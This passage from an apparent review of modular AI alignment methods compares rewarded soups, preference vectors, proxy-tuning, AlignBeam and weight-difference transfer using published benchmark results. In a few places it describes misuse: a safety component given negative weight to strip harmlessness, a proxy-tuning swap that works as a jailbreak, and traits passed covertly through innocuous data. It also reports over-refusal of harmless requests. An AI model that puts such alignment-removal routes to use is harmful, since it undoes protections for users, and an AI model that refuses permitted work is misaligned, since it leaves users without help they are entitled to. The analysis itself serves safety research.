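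A neural network's output doesn't depend linearly on its weights, so it isn't obvious that averaging weights should work. Rame and colleagues rely on the condition, which they tested by experiment, that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the separate models' scores. If two copies score 1 and 3 for factuality, for example, an equal mixture should score at least 2. The condition held for LLaMA-7B on summarisation. They also compared the whole range of trade-offs from averaging with those from separate training runs, using a measure on which lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for separate training on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts, so it came close to a method that takes much more computation.

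The condition depends on the copies starting from the same pretrained model and staying close to it. It fails for networks trained from scratch. The company could therefore average a helpfulness copy and a harmlessness copy of Small, but it couldn't average either with a copy of Other. Unlike a corrector, a rewarded soup works only for the base model it came from.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add weight differences instead of averaging models. For each criterion they train two copies with DPO, one on the preference data and one on the same data with the labels swapped. For harmlessness, this gives a harmless copy and a harmful one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the preference vector φ. The final model is

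θ = θ_base + η_helpful φ_helpful + η_harmless φ_harmless,

where each η sets the strength of one criterion. Using the harmful copy as well as the harmless one matters. On Llama-3.1-8B the harmlessness score was 3.25 with both and 1.27 with the harmless copy alone.

To add a criterion, the developer trains another pair of copies and adds their difference. Liang and colleagues did this on Llama-3.2-3B for honesty and for "psychocounsel", which rewards emotionally supportive answers. A different preference model scored each criterion, so scores can be compared only within a criterion.

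| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Psychocounsel | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful, harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Helpful, harmless, psychocounsel | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, every score is better than the base model's. But harmlessness is lower than with two vectors, and adding the psychocounsel vector without the honesty vector made the model less honest than it was at the start. Liang and colleagues accept that the method doesn't fully resolve such trade-offs. A developer who adds a vector would have to retest the old criteria, which is some of the work a modular design should avoid.

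Liang and colleagues also compared their method, preference vectors, with rewarded soups. On Llama-3.1-8B, preference vectors refused 10.1% of harmless questions and rewarded soups refused 18.9%, although human judges found the soups' answers somewhat more harmless. The difference may come from how the components were trained rather than how they were combined, because the refusal rate rose to 69.8% when Liang and colleagues trained their own copies with PPO, as the soups do. A model that refuses this often would score well on tests of harmlessness alone, so *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025), which compares merging with training on mixed data, sensibly counts over-refusal as part of harmlessness.

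Later work also casts doubt on training each component in isolation. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) argues that if separately trained copies differ too much, the merged model can do badly on every criterion. *Merge and Guide* (2025) finds that a copy trained on one reward isn't always the best even for that reward, and that including other rewards makes training more stable. If so, the best harmlessness component for a mixture would be one also trained for helpfulness. Training components together in this way would improve them but make them less modular, since adding a criterion might mean retraining the old ones.

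A developer can also keep the components outside the target model. *MAVIS* (2025) trains a value model for each criterion and combines their scores during decoding. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) fine-tunes six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, and each of these "community" models comments on the user's question. The target model then summarises all the comments, or bases its answer on the one that best fits a requested value. In a third mode, the target answers once for each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, weighted for instance by each party's share of voters. The first two modes need only text, so they would work on Rented, but the third needs the target's token probabilities.

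In one test, ChatGPT had to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. It was right 60.0% of the time by itself, 65.9% with a prompt asking for diverse values, and 73.0% with the community models. Adding a model for African or Asian culture brought ChatGPT's and Llama 2's answers to an international survey 5% to 7% closer to those of people in the countries concerned, without retraining the other six community models. But on average, the final summary included only about half of the community models' comments. That may be acceptable for political opinions, but a safety component would be of little use if the target model left out its comments half the time.

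### When the criteria conflict

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car. One answer explains how to do it with a wire, and the other suggests calling a locksmith. If the first is labeled more helpful and the second more harmless, MetaAligner's algorithm makes two training examples from the pair. The corrector learns to replace the wire answer with the locksmith answer when the prompt names only harmlessness, and to do the reverse when it names only helpfulness. So a developer who left harmlessness off the list of criteria could end up with a corrector that undoes the target model's safety training.

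No example from this pair, or from any other conflicting pair, names both criteria, because neither answer is better on both. The corrector learns to improve helpfulness and harmlessness together from pairs in which they agree, and it never sees which to favor when they conflict. The HH-RLHF results suggest that the average outcome is good, but the developer can set the balance only by including or omitting a criterion. Yang and colleagues also found that correcting for all four UltraFeedback criteria together worked less well as the target got stronger, while correcting for one at a time gave steadier gains. They attribute this to interactions between the criteria.

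Weights make the balance between criteria explicit. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, asked a model built from a helpfulness component and a safety component how to hack a computer network. With all the weight on helpfulness, it gave practical advice on an attack. With an equal split, it refused, explained that hacking is illegal and pointed to legitimate security resources. With all the weight on safety, it refused in one sentence. Most developers would probably want the middle answer, but an equal split won't be best for every question. A question about baking bread carries no risk, so weight on safety doesn't help, while a dangerous question may need more than half the weight on safety.

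Kong and colleagues measured how much a fixed balance between criteria lowers the score. For each prompt, they tried many mixtures, kept the one that best served a given preference, and compared it with using the preference itself as the weights. With helpfulness and safety counting equally, choosing the best mixture raised the score from 0.582 to 0.655, or 12.4%. On a summarisation task, the largest gain was 24.7%. These gains are upper limits and may be partly due to chance, because each comes from picking the best of many sampled answers.

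Their own method adds a small network that uses the model's activations to set the weights at each layer, so the mixture can change with the prompt. An evolutionary search produces a set of these networks with different balances, and the developer chooses one. On Llama-2-7B, the method scored better than the other adjustable methods in all three tasks, though Kong and colleagues ran most of those methods only once. On a task combining harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, it did worse than training a separate model for each balance. They point out that the method can only mix what its components already do, so its safety is limited by those components. It also gives anyone who has the components an easy way to choose an unsafe mixture.

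A safety rule is often meant to override other criteria rather than be averaged with them. The schools policy may forbid any answer that gives a lethal dose, however helpful the number would be. A developer using fixed weights could raise the safety weight until the model stopped giving lethal doses, but the model would then probably refuse more harmless questions too. With a text-reading corrector, the developer could at least state the rule in words ("harmlessness comes first"), though nobody has shown that MetaAligner would follow a priority it never trained on.

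Sometimes the conflict is in the policy itself, as in the cases from *Stress-Testing Model Specs*. If the schools policy requires the model both to respect a pupil's privacy and to involve an adult when a pupil is at risk, the company has to decide which takes priority before it can label a preference pair or set a weight.

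## Can an aligned model lend its next-token probabilities to another?

A developer can also use a small aligned model to adjust the target's output as it generates each token. The small model processes the same text as the target, and its scores for the next token shift the target's scores, so one small model could in principle serve many targets. By contrast, a corrector can act only after the target has written something, and averaged weights fit only the base model they came from.

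### Adding what tuning changed

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced the best-known version, proxy-tuning. It uses a pair of small models, one tuned and the other the same model before tuning. The difference between their logits shows what tuning changed, and the system adds this difference to the target's logits at every step:

s = s_target + s_tuned − s_untuned.

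The softmax function then turns the sums into probabilities by raising e to the power of each sum and dividing each result by the total of the results. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Target | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Sum | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 63% | 15% |
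| Sorry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 14% | 69% |
| The | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 23% | 15% |

Tuning raised the small model's score for "Sorry" by 2 and lowered its score for "Sure" by 1, so the target's scores move by the same amounts. Subtracting the untuned model's scores cancels the errors that both small models share. If both give "Sydney" the same high score as the capital of Australia, the target's more accurate scores determine the answer.

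### Why the sum should behave like a tuned model

The justification starts from the formula behind DPO for the model that does best under RLHF. If the small tuned model is that optimum for its own starting model, then

π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Multiplying the target's probabilities by this ratio gives

π_target(y|x) · π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x) ∝ π_target(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

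The right-hand side is what RLHF would ideally have produced from the target itself, with the same reward and penalty. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, which gives the proxy-tuning formula. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They extend it to small models that have had only supervised fine-tuning by assuming that this training also maximises some unstated reward.

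The argument is about whole answers, but the system chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the ratio means for a single token. Write s for the text so far, a for the next token and s′ for the text including a. For an optimally tuned model,

β log(π_tuned(a|s) / π_untuned(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

V is the value of a piece of text, meaning the tuned model's expected total reward, minus penalties, from that point on. The right-hand side is called the token's advantage. Proxy-tuning therefore favours tokens that increase this value for the small model.

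The approximation can fail here because the target will write the rest of the answer. A small tuned model might often begin with "Sure" and go on to explain why the request is dangerous. It would then give "Sure" a high probability, so its scores would do little to stop the target from beginning with "Sure" and complying.

### Results on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and its base version to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. The table gives the 70B results. The toxicity test gave the models a list of hateful statements that they had to avoid continuing, so lower scores are better.

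| Model | Win rate on open instructions | Arithmetic | Toxic answers | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 81.3% |
| 70B base | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| 70B base, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 79.6% |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the gap between the base model and its chat version at 13B and 88.1% at 70B. These averages overstate how well the method works. At 70B it closed only about half of the gap in arithmetic, but the average is raised by TruthfulQA's open questions, where proxy-tuning beat the chat model and so closed more than 100% of the gap.

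The base models also start with very low scores because they barely answer questions. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about three-quarters of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. Proxy-tuning still improved on the small model wherever there was room for improvement, but by much less than a reader might infer from the 88.1% figure.

On TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and was only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, which steering from outside would preserve.

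Proxy-tuning worked less well for coding, where a 7B model trained heavily on Python steered the same base models. The steered 70B model solved 70.7% of one set of problems, slightly more than the small coding model's 68.9%, but the small model did better in the other three comparisons. A developer might as well use the small model alone for coding. With a small model tuned on trivia or arithmetic problems instead, proxy-tuning closed 84.0% of the gap at 13B and 86.9% at 70B, and the large models followed the required answer format almost perfectly.

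These results are for 2023 models, and toxicity was the only safety test. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the proxy-tuned models resisted jailbreaks or refused harmless questions.

The method also needs access that companies often don't have. All three models have to process the text at every step, and the system needs the target's score for every token. In one case study, Liu and colleagues used only the five highest log-probabilities from GPT-3.5's API and still improved the model's answers about recent events. Rented returns only text, so the company couldn't do even this.

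### Several criteria at once

The same algebra allows a developer to combine models that have each trained on one criterion. Suppose model π_i is the RLHF optimum for reward r_i, and all the models started from π₀ with the same β. For a combined reward w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M, with weights that add up to 1, the best model is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M)/β) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_M(y|x)^w_M.

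The system takes a weighted average of the models' logits and picks the highest-scoring token, a method Shi and colleagues call multi-objective decoding. It needs only a shared vocabulary, unlike rewarded soups, which average the models' weights. Shi and colleagues prove that averaging weights can miss the best mixture. On Llama 2 7B, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour counting equally, multi-objective decoding scored 12.8% higher than rewarded soups. When the two criteria were harmlessness and humour, it did worse than training afresh for each balance between them.

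They also combined three models of different sizes. CodeTülu has 7 billion parameters and specialises in coding, while the other two have 13 billion and were trained on preference data for safety (HH) and general quality (Ultra).

| Model or weights (code, HH, Ultra) | Coding | Toxic answers | Arithmetic | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTülu alone | 41.7 | 5 | 33 | 49.1 |
| HH alone | 26.2 | 0 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
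| Ultra alone | 27.4 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| Equal weights | 22.0 | 0.01 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 0.58 | 44 | 53.0 |

The combination beat the coding model on every test when that model had most of the weight, but it coded worse than any of the three models alone when the weights were equal. A developer wouldn't need to do any training, but would have to search for good weights and retest each ability.

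Shi and colleagues extend proxy-tuning in the same way. The developer tunes one small model per criterion and adds a weighted sum of the differences to the target's logits. In the example above, the model tuned for harmlessness changes the scores of "Sure", "Sorry" and "The" by (−1.0, +2.0, 0). Suppose another small model, tuned for helpfulness, changes them by (+1.0, −0.5, 0). The target's probability of "Sorry" is then 26% with equal weights and 52% with four-fifths of the weight on harmlessness. None of their main experiments tests this extension, so the evidence for it is the algebra and the fact that its two parts work separately.

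Weights can also be negative, so anyone who can add an alignment component to a model's logits can also subtract one. Shi and colleagues combined a model tuned for helpfulness with one tuned for safety and gave the safety model a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 for the helpfulness model alone to −14.88 for the combination, which gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about burning down a house. They also point out that swapping the two small models in the proxy-tuning formula gives a known method of jailbreaking large models.

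### Alignment as importance weights

The Residual Alignment Model, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, builds on a related idea from statistics called importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution, the proposal distribution, to study another. Each sample's weight is its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Here the unaligned target model is the proposal distribution, and the alignment component estimates the weights.

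If the desired distribution is the RLHF optimum for the target, the weight of answer y is

w(x, y) = π*(y|x) / π_target(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the target but is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice between answers. The rest depends only on the reward and β, so a perfect estimator could be used with different targets without retraining. In practice, an estimator has to learn from particular answers and may misjudge a new target's answers, just as a reused reward model may. Only a test on a target not used in its training would show how well it transfers.

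Choosing among samples is also limited to the answers the target happens to produce, which the formula does not show. If the target begins a refusal only 14% of the time, four samples will contain no refusal in about 55% of cases, and no weighting can then select one. The system would need to draw more samples or apply the weights at each token, before the target has generated a whole answer.

### Models with different vocabularies

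Proxy-tuning works for Large and Support because they share Small's vocabulary. Adding Other's logits to Small's position by position would be meaningless because Other uses a different vocabulary. Its token number 500 may be a different piece of text from Small's, and it may split "Sorry" into two tokens where Small uses one.

One solution is to work with bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for converting a model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. In the example, the target gives "Sure" 63%, "Sorry" 14% and "The" 23%, so the first byte has a 77% chance of being "S" and a 23% chance of being "T". After "S", the next byte has an 82% chance of being "u" and an 18% chance of being "o".

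A real vocabulary makes this harder because many sequences of tokens can spell the same text. The method, ByteSampler, tracks the sequences that cover the text so far, including those whose last token extends past its end. It groups them by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. It can ignore most sequences because a tokenizer splits any given text in only one way, and the model was trained only on those splits. ByteSampler supports byte-pair encoding tokenizers, which most open models use.

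Once all three models predict bytes, proxy-tuning works as before. Hayase and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, with the difference between the predictions of OLMo2-1B-Instruct and OLMo2-1B, both from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-1B-Instruct | Llama, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (instruction-following) | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
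| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

On arithmetic, the combination did far better than either model alone. Llama's 27.8% on MMLU is close to chance for four-option questions, so part of the gain there probably comes from Llama learning to answer in the expected format. On AlpacaEval 2, the combination only matched the small model.

These tests show that some effects of post-training can transfer between model families, but none of them covers safety, and refusals may not transfer as well. Generating text byte by byte also takes several times as many steps as generating it token by token, since an English token averages about four and a half characters.

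### AlignBeam

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) took a more direct route with AlignBeam, which translates an anchor model's likely tokens into the target's vocabulary. At each step:

1. The anchor lists its 50 most likely next tokens.
2. The system turns each one into text and splits that text with the target's tokenizer.
3. If the result is a single target token, its new score is α times the anchor's probability plus 1 − α times the target's. Otherwise the system drops it.
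4. The system rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the anchor gives "Sorry" 80%, "Unfortunately" 10%, "Sure" 5% and "The" 5%. The target's tokenizer splits "Unfortunately" in two, so the system finds no matching token and drops it. With α = 0.5 and the target's probabilities from before, the scores are 0.47 for "Sorry", 0.34 for "Sure" and 0.14 for "The". After the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, "Sorry" has 49%. When the two models come from different families, the system loses about 12% of the anchor's tokens this way.

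AlignBeam doesn't subtract an untuned model's predictions, so the target picks up the anchor's other tendencies and mistakes along with its alignment. To limit this, AlignBeam mixes only the first few tokens, relying on earlier findings that safety training mostly affects an answer's opening. It starts three candidate answers from the three highest-scoring tokens, extends each to six tokens by mixing, and has the target finish them alone. A small judge model then picks the least harmful answer. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, three mixed steps were enough to raise refusals on AdvBench from 17.5% to 92.7%.

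Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was the anchor for all five targets. Three targets were specialized models for medicine, finance and mathematics, and two were general base models. Only Qwen3-8B-Base shared the anchor's vocabulary. The table gives refusal rates for harmful prompts before and after adding AlignBeam.

| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench, standard | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
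| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |
| Average | 38.1% → 91.5% | 25.9% → 76.4% | 19.5% → 21.0% |

This is the clearest evidence that one unchanged anchor can make models from other families refuse plainly worded harmful requests. The anchor also raised AdvBench refusals from 16.4% to 87.3% on Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times its size. The mathematics model needed 20 mixed tokens because, after only six, it would begin a refusal and then answer anyway.

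On WildJailbreak, which contains longer prompts that disguise the request, the average rose by only 1.5 points. Chawla and colleagues blame the short mixed opening, since a target can return to the harmful task afterwards. The anchor may also fail to recognise these attacks. A shared anchor can even make a better-aligned target less safe. When they added AlignBeam to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training, the share of WildJailbreak answers that the benchmark's judge accepted fell from 62.2% to 52.0%.

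An answer counts towards the refusal rate if it contains any of 22 phrases, such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This includes answers that apologise and then comply, and misses refusals that use other wording. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor, only 7.1% of AdvBench answers contained one of the phrases, but the benchmark's judge rated 99.6% harmless. For the five main targets, the average share rated harmless rose from 66.5% to 97.2%, a smaller gain than in the refusal rate. Chawla and colleagues attribute the high starting figure to base models that write nonsense, which is harmless but isn't a refusal.

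### How much comes from the anchor's alignment?

To find out what the anchor's safety training contributes, Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with its base version on Llama-3.1-8B. AdvBench refusals fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, and HarmBench refusals from 79.6% to 52.1%. They conclude that beam search, which develops several candidates and chooses one, accounts for roughly half of the improvement, and the anchor's alignment for the rest.

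The experiment doesn't fully isolate beam search because the system was still mixing in the probabilities of a Qwen base model. A related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, refuses 91.9% of AdvBench prompts on its own. In another test, Chawla and colleagues used the aligned anchor only to choose the three opening tokens and had the judge pick among the finished answers. AdvBench refusals reached just 30.4%. Removing the judge from the full system didn't lower AdvBench refusals. It seems more likely that the "unaligned" anchor was supplying refusals it had learned in pretraining.

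The quality of the anchor affects refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. With a 7B anchor, Qwen2.5-7B-Base refused 94.6% of standard HarmBench prompts and 41.1% of the harmless questions in OR-Bench-Hard. With a 0.5B anchor, it refused fewer of the harmful prompts (70.7%) and more of the harmless questions (62.8%). Chawla and colleagues say that calibration matters more than size, but these two anchors differ in both.

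They also ran proxy-tuning on the same target, which supplies some of the safety evidence missing from the original proxy-tuning paper. With the 7B anchor, 88.6% of proxy-tuned answers and 98.2% of AlignBeam's passed the HarmBench judge, up from 47.3% for the target alone. With the 0.5B anchor, the figures were 62.3% and 80.2%. On WildJailbreak, neither method got above 39% with either anchor. The 7B anchor is as big as the target, so a company that owned the anchor could use it instead, unless the target had knowledge the anchor lacked.

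In another experiment, which closely resembles the company's problem with Support, Chawla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations from a wealth-management chatbot. On Sorry-Bench, a broad set of harmful requests, the share of answers the judge accepted fell from 83.6% to 75.7% after fine-tuning, and AlignBeam raised it to 85.0%. But on WildJailbreak, AlignBeam lowered the share from 81.4% to 62.9%, and on another test the system refused 53 of 100 harmless requests. The refusal counts are unreliable, because the paper reports both 35.6% and 99.0% on AdvBench for what appears to be the same combination of AlignBeam and the original chat model. The judge's results still suggest that borrowed probabilities can repair some damage from fine-tuning while weakening protection that fine-tuning had left intact.

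### The price in harmless refusals and lost ability

Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, though a separate run with the same settings gave only 24.4%. Chawla and colleagues call this over-refusal, but they appear to have counted refusals of both the safe and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The comparison with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, includes tests made up entirely of harmless requests, which measure over-refusal more clearly.

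| Method | HarmBench, standard | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JBB-Benign (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 17.5% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard on answers | 98.2% | 99.4% | 83.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| AlignBeam | 79.6% | 94.4% | 61.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |
| Fixed refusal opening | 82.0% | 97.7% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |

The paper says AlignBeam matches Llama Guard on harmful prompts, but Llama Guard did better on every set of them. AlignBeam's advantage is that it refused fewer harmless requests. The last row weakens the case for AlignBeam more. It comes from starting the answer with "I cannot comply with that request because" and letting the target continue. This needs no anchor and no translation between vocabularies, yet its results were within about three points of AlignBeam's on all five tests.

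Chawla and colleagues tested whether AlignBeam preserves a target's abilities. The mathematics model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, and the medical model's accuracy on MedQA fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The MedQA result is weak evidence. They describe the score as multiple-choice accuracy, and guessing among four or five options should give more than 13.1%, so the model had almost no measured ability to lose. The GSM8K result is more convincing, but both tests used a lighter setting with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive instruction to the anchor. The safety results came from the stricter setting, so no test shows whether a target can reach those refusal rates while keeping its accuracy.

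## Can a change in weights be moved to another model?

Proxy-tuning and AlignBeam need extra models running while the target writes its answer. A developer can instead add a change in weights to the target once, and the target then runs by itself at its usual speed. If this worked well, a developer could align one model, record how training changed its weights, and make the same change in the next model without training it.

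### Adding an old difference to a new base model

In a toy model with only two weights, one sets how strongly a dangerous topic pushes the model towards refusing, and the other sets how strongly a cooking question does.

| | Dangerous topic | Cooking question |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Old model after tuning | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Difference | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| New base model | 0.3 | 0.2 |
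| New base model plus difference | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The new model now refuses dangerous requests and answers cooking questions, although nobody has tuned it. A real model has billions of weights, but the sum is the same:

θ_new,tuned ≈ θ_new + (θ_old,tuned − θ_old).

This assumes that tuning would have changed the new model in nearly the same way as it changed the old one. The developer also needs the old model's weights from both before and after tuning, so the company could try this with Small but not with Rented.

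In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base model from those of Llama 3.0 Instruct and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The table gives accuracy on arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), school science (ARC), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

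| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 79.2 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 82.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 82.4 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 83.8 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

Adding the change in weights to a base model that barely followed instructions made it follow them slightly better than Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct. But on five of the six tests, the new combination scores within about a point of Llama 3.0 Instruct, which the developer already had (see the second and third rows). The two base models score within two points of each other on every test, so the new base had little improvement to offer.

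Most of the progress between the two releases seems to have come from post-training. When Lin and colleagues did the reverse, adding the Llama 3.1 weight difference to the 3.0 base, its MATH score reached 44.7, compared with 28.8 for Llama 3.0 Instruct. A developer who reuses an old difference gets the old post-training, presumably with its faults, and misses any later improvements.

*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) applies the same formula to the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. On average, the resulting model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance. This figure is a share of the total score, not of the improvement, so it does not show that the transfer is close to a full replacement. Measured the same way, the combined 8B model in the table reaches 92% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average, and the older Llama 3.0 Instruct reaches 90% with no transfer.

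Neither result shows whether alignment transfers to another model. The tests that Lin and colleagues ran measure ability and instruction-following, but not refusals, over-refusal or resistance to jailbreaks. The 95% figure for ParamΔ is an overall average, so it can't show what happened to refusals. A model that had learned to follow instructions but no longer refused dangerous ones would do well on IFEval. The company could easily try the addition, since it takes no training, but it would have to run a full set of safety tests on the result.

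Lin and colleagues also tried a case closer to the company's position with Support. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the Turkish score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the fine-tuned 3.0 model. Malagasy rose from 27.6% to 32.3%. Sinhala fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned 3.0 model. If Small had a closely related successor, the company could therefore try moving Support's customer-service training to it. These tests also don't measure whether the successor's own safety training would survive the addition.

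### How closely related the models must be

Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are closely related. To test how different two models can be for a transfer to still work, Lin and colleagues used five snapshots that the Allen Institute for AI had saved while pretraining OLMo 2 7B. Snapshots 1, 2 and 3 come from general pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Snapshots 4 and 5 come from a short later stage on higher-quality and more technical text, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. The team fine-tuned each snapshot on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the resulting change in weights to the other snapshots. These are the GSM8K scores for snapshots 3, 4 and 5.

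| Difference taken from | Added to snapshot 3 | Added to snapshot 4 | Added to snapshot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Snapshot 1 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Snapshot 2 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Snapshot 3 | 60.4 (own) | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Snapshot 4 | 22.6 | 75.7 (own) | 77.1 |
| Snapshot 5 | 24.0 | 72.9 | 75.5 (own) |

A weight difference moved between snapshots 4 and 5 worked about as well as direct fine-tuning. But the differences from snapshots 1 and 2 reduced the share of problems snapshot 5 solved from two-thirds to less than one-fifth. All five snapshots have the same shape and come from a single training run, so a difference can seriously harm a model even when it has the right shape and comes from an earlier version of that model.

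Lin and colleagues infer that transfer works best when two models are linearly connected, meaning that every model on the straight line between their weights also performs well. The averaged copies in rewarded soups depend on a similar condition. Lin and colleagues also conclude that stronger models make better use of a difference taken from another model. The experiment can't fully separate a model's strength from its closeness to the source, because snapshots 4 and 5, the two strongest, are only 6,000 steps apart, while snapshots 1, 2 and 3 are roughly 300,000 steps apart. Snapshots 3 and 4, which are also 6,000 steps apart, give the claim some support, because the difference from snapshot 3 raised snapshot 4's score by about 4 points, while the difference from snapshot 4 lowered snapshot 3's by about 2.

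Instruction following transferred across a wider gap between models than mathematics did. In a separate test, the team took the difference between the finished OLMo 2 base model and its fully post-trained version and added it to snapshot 3. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.4% to only 40.2%, less than half of the finished chat model's 85.3%. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the finished chat model's 75.6%. Answering in the requested form may depend less on the base model than arithmetic does. The same might be true of refusing harmful requests, which would make alignment easier to move, but the experiment didn't test refusals.

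A borrowed difference can also be a starting point for more training. Snapshot 5 scored 19.6% with the harmful difference from snapshot 1 added, but fine-tuning raised this to 78.6%, slightly above the 75.5% from ordinary fine-tuning. Models that began with a borrowed difference generally learned faster and reached higher final scores. Part of this may be due to repetition, since the difference came from training on the same examples. A developer who can do some training has little to lose by starting this way, but would save only part of each training run.

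Ordinary-looking training data can sometimes move a trait between models as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed the same obsession, even though the data contained no mention of cats. The researchers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

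A list of numbers contains no argument for liking cats, so the student's preference needs another explanation. A plausible one is that learning to copy the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the same direction as the change that produced the teacher's behaviour. If so, the effect should depend on the two models starting from nearly the same weights, as adding a difference does. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, the usual way of training adapters, so the effect may be narrower than it first appeared. In any case, a developer who has an old model write training data for its successor can't rule out unwanted traits just by reading the data.

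### Matching the coordinates of two networks

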